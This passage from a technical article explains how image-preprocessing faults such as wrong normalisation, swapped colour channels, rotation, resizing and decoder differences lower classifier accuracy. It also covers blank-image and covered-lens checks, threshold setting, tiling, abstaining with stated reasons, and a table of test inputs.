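Resizing functions with the same name can also give different results, as Pillow's and OpenCV's bilinear methods do. Swapping the red and blue channels turns the orange goldfish blue. A phone may store a photograph sideways with a tag for the rotation needed to display it upright, and a pipeline that ignores the tag gives the network a sideways picture. If a pipeline squeezes a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph into a square without cropping, a round fishbowl becomes an oval three quarters as wide as it is high.

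Apart from the refused file, these differences can all cause silent errors.

### One pixel in the wrong range

Networks expect different ranges of input values. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) reports that MobileNet takes values from −1 to 1 and DenseNet from 0 to 1. The newer SigLIP 2 also needs values from −1 to 1, because its normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 (*Vision4PPG*, 2025).

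For a range of −1 to 1, the pipeline divides each stored value by 255, doubles it and subtracts 1. Suppose a developer only divides by 255. The orange pixel from the goldfish then enters the network as follows:

| Channel | Stored value | Expected input | Actual input | Stored value the actual input represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 0.569 | 0.784 | 227.5 |
| Green | 120 | −0.059 | 0.471 | 187.5 |
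| Blue | 40 | −0.686 | 0.157 | 147.5 |

The network receives a pale peach colour instead of orange. In general, a stored value v acts as 127.5 + v/2, so white stays white, black becomes middle grey and the contrast halves. Qiu and colleagues compare the result to a washed-out photograph. Recognition still partly works, which makes the fault hard to notice.

### Faults tested one at a time

To measure the damage from preprocessing faults, Qiu and colleagues ran image classifiers in Android applications and introduced one fault at a time. The applications read ImageNet pictures from storage instead of the camera, so the correct and faulty pipelines processed the same files.

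| Fault | Loss of top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Different resizing function | 1–3 |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19 |
| Wrong normalisation range | Up to 20 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 21–39 |

Rotation did the most harm, even though Qiu and colleagues say that most of the networks had learned from randomly rotated and flipped pictures.

In *MLModelScope*, Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) found that swapping the red and blue channels had a similar effect, lowering the accuracy of six networks by 11 to 14 percentage points. They also left out the central crop, which for Inception-v3 keeps 87.5% of the picture before resizing.

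Omitting the crop lowered accuracy by 0.14 points for Inception-v3, 2.01 points for MobileNet and about 1.5 points for each of the other four networks. The paper's text gives a range of 1.45 to 7.5 points, which its table does not support. The paper also warns that the order of number conversion and normalisation matters, but changing the order moved top-1 accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

### Decoders and resizing methods

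*SysNoise* (2023) reports smaller faults on 26 ImageNet classifiers. The networks learned from pictures prepared with DALI, Nvidia's image-loading library, and the tests then switched the decoder or the resizing method. Six of the networks lost accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Other decoders, average loss | Other resizing, average loss | Other resizing, largest loss |
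|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.12 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost the most from resizing. Larger networks in the same family usually lost less than smaller ones. The transformers were more sensitive to converting the colours to a video format and back. ViT-Base lost 0.93 points and Swin-Base 0.97, but ResNet-50 lost only 0.09.

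Wang and colleagues had earlier built ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet prepared with several decoders and resizing methods. Their ResNet-50 scored 77.4% with Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg and 78.1% with DALI. The better result with DALI is surprising because they state that all their networks were trained with Pillow. However, their four MobileNetV2 networks have the same accuracies with DALI, to two decimal places, as the ones in *SysNoise*. At least these four were probably trained on images decoded with DALI, and the gap would then be the accuracy lost by switching to another decoder.

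The two papers also report different results for FFmpeg. In ImageNet-S, it gives the same accuracy as Pillow. In SysNoise, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's decoder falls from 76.4% to 75.3% when FFmpeg decodes the images. Different versions or settings may explain the difference, so a library's name alone does not specify the decoder.

Another experiment in *SysNoise* trained a separate ResNet-50 with each resizing method and tested it with the others. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

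| Resizing in training | Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| Random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 75.8 |

The network trained on pictures resized with Pillow's smooth bilinear method loses more than four points when nearest-neighbour resizing introduces aliasing. A network trained with OpenCV's bilinear method loses about 1.5 points in the same situation, probably because its training pictures already contained some aliasing.

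Choosing the resizing method at random during training keeps accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4%, but lowers it by 0.4 points with Pillow's bilinear method. This is a useful compromise when the developer doesn't know which software will run the classifier. If the software is known, copying the training pipeline is simpler and avoids the loss. Adapting the network during use can increase the loss. With TENT, which adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, ResNet-50 lost an average of 4.81 points when the decoder changed, compared with 0.98 without it.

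### Evidence from 2026

These accuracy figures date from 2020 to 2023, and more recent classifiers may lose more or less accuracy. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tests injected faults, including reversed colour channels, but it also uses older networks, such as ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Other recent work shows that the causes persist but does not repeat the accuracy tests on current classifiers.

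*From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) reports that libraries still differ in how they choose crops, round values and handle pictures too small for a crop. In *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, Shocher (2026) shrank 50 picture crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in two to five steps. With common libraries, the number of steps changed some of the classifiers' top predictions. An application that shrinks a saved, already reduced copy can therefore produce a different label from one that shrinks the original. Shocher did not measure how many predictions were correct.

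Preprocessing can have a much larger effect on other tasks. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) compares resizing pictures to 512 pixels with keeping their original size. For pictures generated by BigGAN, this choice changed one detector's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.528. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random generated picture above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

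*How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) notes that vision-language models on phones and other small devices usually keep the preprocessing from their original training to avoid losing accuracy. Copying these steps may not be enough, because the camera's own processing also affects the input tensor. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an earlier phone study by Cidon and colleagues, in which 14% to 17% of images were classified differently on at least one phone model.

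### Stretched ultrasound images

Stretched proportions caused a large error in a medical study. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) used a small network that outlines a fetus's head in an ultrasound image so that software can calculate the head's circumference. The network was trained on hospital images of 768 by 512 pixels, and the researchers then applied it to upright images of 987 by 1,424 pixels from a $1,350 handheld probe.

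Direct resizing to 768 by 512 shrinks the height about 2.2 times as much as the width, so a round head becomes a flat ellipse. Letterboxing avoids the distortion but leaves the picture only 355 pixels wide. A third method uses the letterboxed picture to locate the head, crops a window with the right proportions from the original, and runs the network again on the crop.

Gao and colleagues tested five trained copies of the network on 18 handheld images and compared the results with measurements from hospital scans on the same day:

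| Preparation | Mean absolute difference (mm) | Standard deviation across the five copies (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct resizing | 49.45 | 12.03 |
| Letterboxing | 16.59 | 0.57 |
| Letterboxing, then cropping | 16.12 | 0.62 |

Direct resizing gave an error of about 16% of the average head circumference, which was 312 mm. It also made the results vary much more between copies of the network.

Even the best preprocessing left an error 6.9 times the network's mean difference of 2.34 mm on hospital images. Gao and colleagues attribute roughly a third of the total degradation to preprocessing. Measured in millimetres, the share is 71%, because the best preprocessing removed 33.3 mm of the 47.1 mm gap between the direct-resizing and hospital results.

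Some of the remaining difference came from comparing two machines. The network's error was 10.48 mm instead of 16.12 mm when measured against a manual tracing of the same handheld image. But the person tracing could see the hospital measurements, which may have influenced the tracings. The additional crop's half-millimetre advantage is too small to mean much with 18 images from one clinic.

The error in millimetres cannot be converted into a loss of classification accuracy. A circumference depends directly on shape, but a classifier may still recognise a stretched zebra by its stripes. Mistakes are more likely between classes that differ mainly in proportions, since a stretched football can look like a rugby ball.

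An ordinary test can easily miss this fault. The hospital images already had the proportions the network expected, so direct resizing and letterboxing gave identical results on them. Tests of a classifier could miss the same fault if all the test pictures have the same proportions as its training images.

### When the pipeline makes the network look wrong

A preprocessing fault can change what an edge-case test measures. With the wrong range from the pixel example, a black frame reaches the network as middle grey. Results for black and grey can differ, as they did for ViM on the vision transformer.

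Grayscale tests can also mislead because swapping the channels does not change an image in which all three are equal. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 74% of colour photographs and 62% of grey ones. If a channel swap in the pipeline lowers the colour result to 60%, the grey result stays at 62%, and removing colour seems to improve accuracy. The tester might wrongly conclude that the network does not rely on colour, because the swap lowered only the colour result.

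Using different resizing methods in training and use can cause failures on large files. Two methods may produce nearly the same tensor from a 300-pixel photograph but very different ones from a 12,000-pixel scan. A failure on the scan can then look as if the network can't handle large images.

Changing the network may also hide a fault in the pipeline. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* explains that a network's first layer can absorb a linear change to each colour channel. In the pixel example, the expected input is twice the actual input, minus 1. Doubling the first layer's weights and adjusting its biases therefore restores its output, except near the picture's border, where the layer pads the image with zeros. The classifier works again, but it will fail when somebody corrects the pipeline.

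### Comparing tensors step by step

A tester can run the same file through the deployed pipeline and a reference implementation, then compare the arrays after each step to locate the source of a failure. ML-EXray automates this comparison for applications on phones and other devices.

The reference should come from the code that prepared the training or evaluation images, run with the same library versions. Qiu and colleagues warn that application developers often have to write a reference themselves and may repeat the wrong assumption in it. Dakkak and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by accompanying the model with a text file that lists the colour order, crop, resizing method and normalisation values in the sequence the pipeline applies them.

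The comparison then takes five steps:

1. **Prepare the files.** Choose a colour photograph that is not square, with an object away from the centre and clear areas of red and blue. Save it as a PNG, a JPEG and a JPEG with a rotation tag, and add the edge-case file that failed. The decoded pixels of the PNG should match exactly. If only the JPEG differs, the decoder is the likely cause.
2. **Save the arrays.** Record the output of both pipelines after decoding, channel conversion, resizing, cropping and normalisation. Compare the dimensions, number types, smallest and largest values, and individual pixels.
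3. **Find the first difference.** Then pass the reference array to the next step of the pipeline in use. Otherwise, an early fault changes every later array and can hide a second one.
4. **Test the suspected cause.** Swap red and blue in one array and compare again, as ML-EXray's channel check does. For a rotation fault, turn the picture by 90 degrees. If the range is wrong as in the pixel example, every actual value equals half the expected value plus 0.5.
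5. **Exchange the final tensors.** Run both tensors through the reference version of the network, then run the reference tensor through the version in use.

ML-EXray measures the size of a difference by dividing the root-mean-square difference by the range of the output values. For the orange pixel, the differences are 0.216, 0.529 and 0.843, so the root mean square is 0.588, and dividing by the full range of 2 gives 0.29. A decoder difference of one brightness level gives only 0.004. Some small differences still matter, because small decoder differences lower the accuracy of some of the networks above by about one point.

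The results of the final step point to the source of the failure. "Pass" here means that the system gives the expected result:

| Reference tensor, reference network | Tensor in use, reference network | Reference tensor, network in use | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Any result | Any result | The network itself |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The pipeline |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The converted network or the software that runs it |

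More than one part can be faulty, so the tester should repeat the comparison after each repair.

Qiu and colleagues found a fault of the kind in the last row when they converted MobileNetV3 to 8-bit numbers for a phone and its accuracy fell to 0%. They compared the outputs layer by layer and found that the error jumped at the average-pooling layers. Such a network may give the same answer for every picture, and no change to the preprocessing would help.

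A bug in the model's code can also make an image's result depend on the other images in the batch. *torchtest2* (2026) describes such a bug in the timm library's version of GCViT, a vision transformer. The code mixed up information from different images, which changed the logits by up to 0.01, when their average magnitude was 0.21. Replacing one function call fixed the bug. Testers should therefore run each edge-case image both alone and in a batch with ordinary photographs.

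## Handling unusual images before they reach the classifier

The order of checks and conversions matters because one step can hide a fault that a later step is meant to detect. Suppose a faulty camera produces a plain white image of 10,000 by 1,000 pixels. Letterboxing turns it into a white band across a black square, and a check for blank images that runs afterwards accepts it because of the strong contrast.

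### Ten steps in order

The order below avoids such conflicts. The last column separates recommendations that rest on measurements from those that rest on engineering judgement.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the format and dimensions from the file header | Decoding is what fills the memory | Arithmetic |
| 2. Refuse files outside the limits for bytes, pixels, side length and proportions | A refusal here costs almost nothing | Judgement |
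| 3. Decode the file and turn the picture upright | Networks lose accuracy on sideways pictures | Measured |
| 4. Convert to 8-bit RGB, with one explicit rule per file type | Later checks need values on a known scale | Measured for swapped channels, otherwise arithmetic |
| 5. Check for missing content and, if the task needs it, missing colour | Padding and brightening can add contrast to a blank | Partly measured |
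| 6. Shrink with averaging, then repeat the blank check | Shrinking can erase fine patterns | Measured for averaging, judgement for the second check |
| 7. Crop, letterbox or cut into tiles | The choice decides which objects the network receives | Judgement, though one study measured the harm of stretching |
| 8. Normalise with the training code | A wrong range lowers accuracy without an error message | Measured |
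| 9. Run the network and an OOD detector | Simple checks miss unfamiliar objects | Measured |
| 10. Return a class or a stated reason for abstaining | An operator can act on a reason | Judgement |

The pixel limit depends on the available memory. If a server can spare 4 GB for images, runs four workers and needs 16 bytes per pixel at the peak, the limit is 4 billion / (4 × 16) = 62.5 million pixels. A file format's own maximum can be too high. For WebP, Pillow gives a maximum of 16,383 pixels per side, which allows 268 million pixels. Pillow also allows dimensions of zero, so the pipeline needs a minimum size as well. Aspect ratio needs a separate limit, because a strip of 4,096 by 3 pixels has only 12,288 pixels and would pass the pixel limit.

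Steps 6 and 8 can conflict. Averaging protects against aliasing, but a network trained on images resized without averaging may lose about a percentage point of accuracy when the resizing method changes. One compromise is to shrink very large images by averaging to about twice the training size, then resize them the rest of the way with the method used in training. This is a judgement, and the extra step can change some predictions, so the developer should measure accuracy with it.

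### The variance check

The simplest blank check measures how much the pixel values vary:

Var = (1/N) Σ (x_i − μ)²

Here x_i is the value of pixel i, N is the number of pixels and μ is their average. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, in brightness levels. Four invented frames show how the check behaves:

| Frame | Pixel values | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
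| Black | All 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered lens with sensor noise | 25% at 1, 50% at 3, 25% at 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| The same, but one pixel in 1,000 is stuck at 255 | As above, plus the stuck pixels | 65 | 8.1 |
| Fog with a distant tree | 90% at 205, 8% at 195, 2% at 165 | 37 | 6.1 |

The fog picture has an average of 203.4, so its variance is 0.9 × 1.6² + 0.08 × 8.4² + 0.02 × 38.4² = 37.4. A photograph of snow gives similar numbers. A variance threshold of 25, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5, catches the first two frames and accepts the fog. But the stuck pixels raise the covered frame's variance above the fog's, and then no variance threshold can catch the covered frame and still accept the fog.

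One solution is to ignore the most extreme pixel values. The Python library scikit-image offers such a check, documented under *skimage.exposure*. By default, it takes the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles and calls a picture low in contrast if this range is below 5% of the full scale. The covered frame with stuck pixels has a range of 5 − 1 = 4 levels, or 1.6%, so the check catches it. The fog picture has a range of 205 − 165 = 40 levels, or 15.7%, and passes. But if the tree filled only 0.5% of the frame, the check would ignore it, the range would drop to 10 levels, or 3.9%, and the pipeline would reject a real photograph.

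Shrinking the frames by averaging can also separate them. When a 1,920 by 1,080 frame shrinks to a height of 256, each new pixel averages about 18 old ones. If the noise and stuck pixels are independent of one another, the variance falls from 65 to about 3.7. The fog's variance hardly changes because the tree covers many neighbouring pixels, so a threshold of 25 now separates the two. Compression and noise reduction in the camera make neighbouring pixels more alike, so the variance will fall less on real frames.

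Running the percentile check both at full size and after shrinking helps identify the cause of a failure. A picture that fails at full size probably came from a covered lens or a failed sensor. One that passes at full size but fails after shrinking, such as a pattern of one-pixel stripes, lost its content during resizing.

Colour can cause errors in either check. If the software calculates one variance over all the numbers in a plain orange frame of (200, 120, 40), it gets 4,267 because the three channels differ. Converting to brightness first avoids this error but makes the red berry and green leaf from the grayscale example look blank, since both become 81. It is safer to calculate the variance of each channel separately and use the largest.

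These checks also depend on the scale of the pixel values. A variance threshold of 25 for values up to 255 becomes 0.00038 for values up to 1. The percentile check uses the full range of the data type, so a scan with 12-bit values in a 16-bit file can fail it. A scan that uses 70% of its 4,095 levels covers only 4.4% of the 16-bit range. The percentile check should therefore run after the conversion in step 4.

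### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from ordinary pictures taken by the same camera, including fog, snow and night scenes. The tester calculates the score of each one and chooses a threshold that refuses an acceptable share. Covered-lens frames then show how many blanks the threshold misses. In an invented example with 1,000 ordinary pictures and 200 covered frames, the results are:

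| Minimum standard deviation | Ordinary pictures refused | Covered frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,000 | 120 of 200 |
| 2 | 1 of 1,000 | 30 of 200 |
| 5 | 6 of 1,000 | 4 of 200 |
| 10 | 31 of 1,000 | 0 of 200 |

The camera described earlier produces 864,000 frames a day, of which eight or nine are black. Raising the minimum from 2 to 5 catches about one more blank a day and refuses about 4,300 more ordinary frames. The change is worthwhile only if missing a blank does at least roughly 3,800 times as much harm as refusing a good frame. The first row shows no refusals among 1,000 pictures, but the true refusal rate could still be 0.3%, or about 2,600 frames a day.

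Researchers usually set the threshold to keep 95% of normal inputs, as Ahmed and colleagues did for the separate input gate on their vision-language models. On this camera, that threshold would reject 43,200 good frames a day, so 95% is a poor default for a product.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader check for software that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The check measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training picture. Entropy is low when a few brightness values account for most pixels. The check uses these measurements to set a usual range for each property, with a cut-off such as 1%, and rejects a new picture if any of the four falls outside its range. If each range alone excludes 1% of ordinary pictures, the four together exclude between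 1% and 4%, depending on how many pictures fall outside more than one range.

Dario and colleagues define "availability cost" as the share of safe cases that a monitor wrongly rejects, where a case is safe if the model would have been right. Rejecting a foggy picture that the classifier would have mislabelled therefore does not raise it. The normal data also need checking first. Only 64% of the 12,212 pictures in the training set matched the landing positions and angles the researchers wanted the system to handle, and they removed the rest.

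A threshold that works in development may not work in use. In *Edges Before Embeddings*, Tran Thanh (2026) trained a small network to sort pictures into sharp, blurred and uncertain. The network scored perfectly on the validation pictures, so Tran Thanh could not use them to find the best threshold and recommends setting it on a small sample of real traffic. The F1 score of 0.98, which combines missed and false detections, excludes the uncertain pictures and comes from one training run on one kind of blur. Tran Thanh also notes that the usual edge-based blur measure fails on smooth but sharp scenes. Fresh snow is an example.

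### Evidence from surveillance cameras

In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested a covered-lens detector for surveillance video. It compares each frame's average brightness and texture (the average difference between neighbouring pixels) with those of recent normal frames. The detector never adds a suspicious frame to the normal ones, so a cover that stays on for hours does not become the new normal. The detector would probably accept gradually thickening fog as normal, which helps to avoid false alarms, but it might also accept slowly accumulating dirt.

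Their main test used artificial covers on 80 short clips, with these alarm rates:

| Rule | Covered (%) | Normal (%) | Lighting changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 93.8 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| Texture below 45% of the recent level | 96.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Large average difference from a normal frame | 98.8 | 31.3 | 100.0 |

The simple texture rule detected covered lenses about as well as the full detector, whose advantage came from clips in which the whole scene suddenly changed. On real outdoor pictures from two other cameras, the detector raised false alarms on at most 0.9% of normal pictures but recognised only 20% to 39% of obstructed lenses. In a further test on video, thresholds chosen to limit false alarms to 5% on one camera did not reliably do so on another, so each camera needs its own threshold.

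With the settings in the main test, the detector can also miss completely black frames. The cover rule applies only if the average brightness is between 60 and 120, and the rule for sudden changes requires a change of more than 80 levels. If a lens cap blacks out a scene with an average of 70, the average drops to 0 and triggers neither rule. During start-up, the detector treats any frame with an average below 15 as covered. Applying this rule all the time would catch black frames, although a camera that works at night would need a lower limit.

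### Cropping, letterboxing and tiling

A central crop suits photographs in which the object is large and near the middle, as in most ImageNet pictures. Letterboxing is better when the object may be at the edge but is still large enough to recognize after shrinking. If objects are small and could be anywhere, the pipeline needs to split the image into tiles.

Tiles should overlap so that their edges do not cut every copy of an object. If the overlap is at least as wide and high as the object, one tile always contains all of it. For tiles of side t with overlap o, a picture of width W needs

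tiles across = (W − o) / (t − o), rounded up

The 6,000 by 4,000 pixel photograph contains an object 200 pixels wide. Covering the photograph with 224-pixel tiles that overlap by 200 pixels would take 242 × 159 = 38,478 tiles. Halving its width and height first reduces the object's width and the required overlap to 100 pixels, so 24 × 16 = 384 tiles are enough.

More tiles also give the OOD detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of tiles that contain no known object. If the errors are independent, a picture of 384 such tiles produces at least one false label 98% of the time. Keeping that figure below 5% requires an error rate of no more than about 0.013% per tile. Neighbouring tiles overlap, so real errors are not independent, and the tester should measure how often whole pictures produce a false label.

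The pipeline should treat a blank tile differently from a blank picture. Many good photographs contain tiles of clear sky or snow, so the pipeline can skip a blank tile and should abstain only if every tile is blank or unrecognised.

### Refusing, repairing or accepting

An unusual picture needs no treatment if it still contains what the task requires. CleanVision, a software package that looks for faulty pictures in image collections, has built-in checks for dark, bright, grayscale, low-information and oddly sized pictures. In its example collection of 607 pictures, at least half have the same size, so it flags 109 others as oddly sized. According to its documentation, dark pictures may be normal in an astronomy collection. A flag is a reason to look at a picture, and a pipeline that rejected every flagged picture would lose many good ones.

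The pipeline can repair an image when the correct result is known. It can turn a picture according to its rotation tag, and it can copy a grayscale image's single channel three times without adding false information. It needs a known divisor to scale a 12-bit scan and a chosen background to flatten a transparent drawing. If any of this information is missing, the pipeline should reject the file rather than use a guess.

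When content is missing or badly damaged, asking for another picture is better. Tran Thanh argues that a "please retake" message usually helps a user with an unreadable receipt more than an artificially sharpened version does. This is a judgement about products, and the paper did not compare the two responses. Asking for a retake works for a person holding a phone but not for an archive whose originals no longer exist.

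The blank check has to run before any change of contrast, because brightening an image can hide a fault. By default, scikit-image's function for stretching contrast moves the darkest value to 0 and the brightest to 255. The covered frame with values of 1, 3 and 5 then has values of 0, 127 and 255, and its variance rises from 2 to more than 8,000. As a result, the frame passes the blank check even though it contains only noise.

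Channel conversion can hide missing colour in the same way. To feed a single-channel photograph of tomatoes to a ripeness classifier, the pipeline copies the one channel into all three colour channels. The tensor then has the right shape and high variance, and an OOD detector may also accept it because the picture clearly shows tomatoes. The pipeline should record the conversion and abstain if the task needs colour.

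Checking the differences between channels can miss a grayscale image that has a tint. For example, an old, yellowish scan might store each pixel's red, green and blue values as its brightness multiplied by 1, 0.95 and 0.8. A pixel with brightness 200 is then stored as (200, 190, 160), so its channels differ by up to 40 levels. The pipeline can still recognise such a scan because the ratios between the channels are nearly the same at every pixel.

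### Returning a reason

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, show what can happen when a program treats a failure as an ordinary number. They tested 14 unusual files on their system, which combines five scores from three detectors to judge whether a picture is AI-generated. No detector failed on the grayscale, palette, 16-bit or 6,000 by 6,000 pixel files, though the scores may still have been wrong. The system correctly returned an error for an empty file, a damaged file and a text file named as a JPEG.

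When the system was given a 1 by 1 pixel image, four of its five detector scores were missing. The remaining score put the probability of AI generation at 1.9%, but the system reported 99.85%. Its final stage had not been trained to handle missing scores, and it returned 99.95% when all five were missing. For a strip of 4,096 by 3 pixels, three scores were missing and the system reported 99.91%, although both remaining scores were below 30%. The system did warn that some detectors had failed. A rule that averages the available scores, but abstains unless they come from at least two different network designs, would have prevented both errors. Singh and colleagues tested only one system, so their results do not show how common such failures are.

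Among the 2,080 ordinary test pictures, no detector failed even once. The problem appeared only when Singh and colleagues made unusual files on purpose.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) proposes a simple rule for a system that answers questions about videos. The system abstains if it cannot read the model's output, if the answer or confidence is missing, or if the confidence is below a threshold, so the designer can check every reason for abstaining. The last condition is safer written as "accept only if the confidence is at least the threshold", because a failed calculation can produce the value NaN, "not a number". The test "is NaN below 0.5?" returns false, so a program that refuses only low values would accept NaN.

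When a system declines to classify an image, its message should say why. In an example from *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (2026), the nearest known class for a blurred car was "loggerhead turtle". The system abstained and gave heavy blur and weak, conflicting matches as its reasons. An operator who reads this can clean or refocus the camera, which a bare "unknown" would not suggest.

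*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, recommends that designers specify five things for each check: the assumption, the signal and how often to measure it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who resolves the problem. For a blank-image check on a factory camera, a designer could assume that the lens is uncovered, measure the percentile range of every frame, set the threshold at 5%, require a stop within one second, and have the shift supervisor resolve the problem. The framework also treats frequent interventions as a possible sign of shrinking safety margins, so the daily refusal rate is worth recording. These recommendations are engineering judgement.

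### Twelve test inputs

The limits in this table are examples: 62.5 million pixels, at least 32 pixels per side and proportions of at most 20 to 1.

| Input | Expected result | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Single-channel photograph of a goldfish | Same label as its three-channel grey copy | Both files give the same final tensor |
| Single-channel photograph of tomatoes, ripeness task | Abstain: no colour | No class, and the reason matches |
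| Completely black frame | Abstain: no content | The network does not run |
| Covered lens with noise and stuck pixels | Abstain: no content | Percentile range is below 5% |
| Fog with a large, faint known object | Keep the label | Both blank checks pass, and the label is correct |
| One-pixel black and white stripes, shrunk to half | Abstain: detail lost in resizing | First blank check passes, second fails |
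| Black drawing on a transparent background | Same label as on white | Tensor matches that of a copy already on white |
| Photograph cut off halfway through the file | Refuse: incomplete file | Decoder reports an error and the program continues |
| 1 × 1 pixel | Refuse: too small | Refusal comes before decoding |
| 4,096 × 3 pixels | Refuse: extreme proportions | Refusal comes before decoding |
| Plain white PNG, 20,000 × 20,000 pixels | Refuse: too many pixels | Memory use hardly changes |
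| Sideways 12-bit panorama in a 16-bit file, goldfish near one end | Keep the label | A tile with the whole fish returns "goldfish" |

The test should check the reason for each result as well as the result itself. If the pipeline refuses the 1 by 1 picture for lack of content, the result looks right, but the size limit did not work. The incomplete file needs particular attention because Singh and colleagues' system scored a truncated PNG, and none of its detectors abstained.

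### Three inputs traced

The frame from the covered lens is a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour JPEG. Its pixel count, about 2 million, and its proportions are within the limits, and it needs no rotation or conversion. Its percentile range is 1.6%, below the 5% threshold, so the pipeline stops at step 5 and returns "no content". If the developer had used only the variance of the full-sized frame, the frame would have passed that step because of its stuck pixels, and the second blank check would have rejected it after shrinking.

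The tomato photograph is a single-channel PNG of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. It passes the size limits, and step 4 copies its channel three times and records the conversion. The image has more than enough variation to pass the content check. The colour check then returns "no colour" because the record shows that the image was converted and the ripeness task needs colour. The same file would continue to the network if the task were to distinguish tomatoes from cucumbers.

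The panorama is stored as 1,000 by 12,000 pixels, with a tag that rotates it to 12,000 by 1,000. Its proportions are 12 to 1 and it has 12 million pixels, so it is within both limits. Step 4 divides the values by 4,095, scales them to 8 bits and copies the channel. The fish is 200 pixels wide and close to the left edge, so a central crop would miss it. The pipeline therefore halves the picture's width and height and cuts it into 48 × 4 = 192 overlapping tiles. It skips the blank tiles, and the classifier labels a tile containing the whole fish "goldfish".

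If the pipeline divided by 65,535 by mistake, a standard deviation of 50 levels would shrink to about 3. The panorama would then fail the variance check with the message "no content". Since the picture plainly has content, the tester would know to look at the conversion step.
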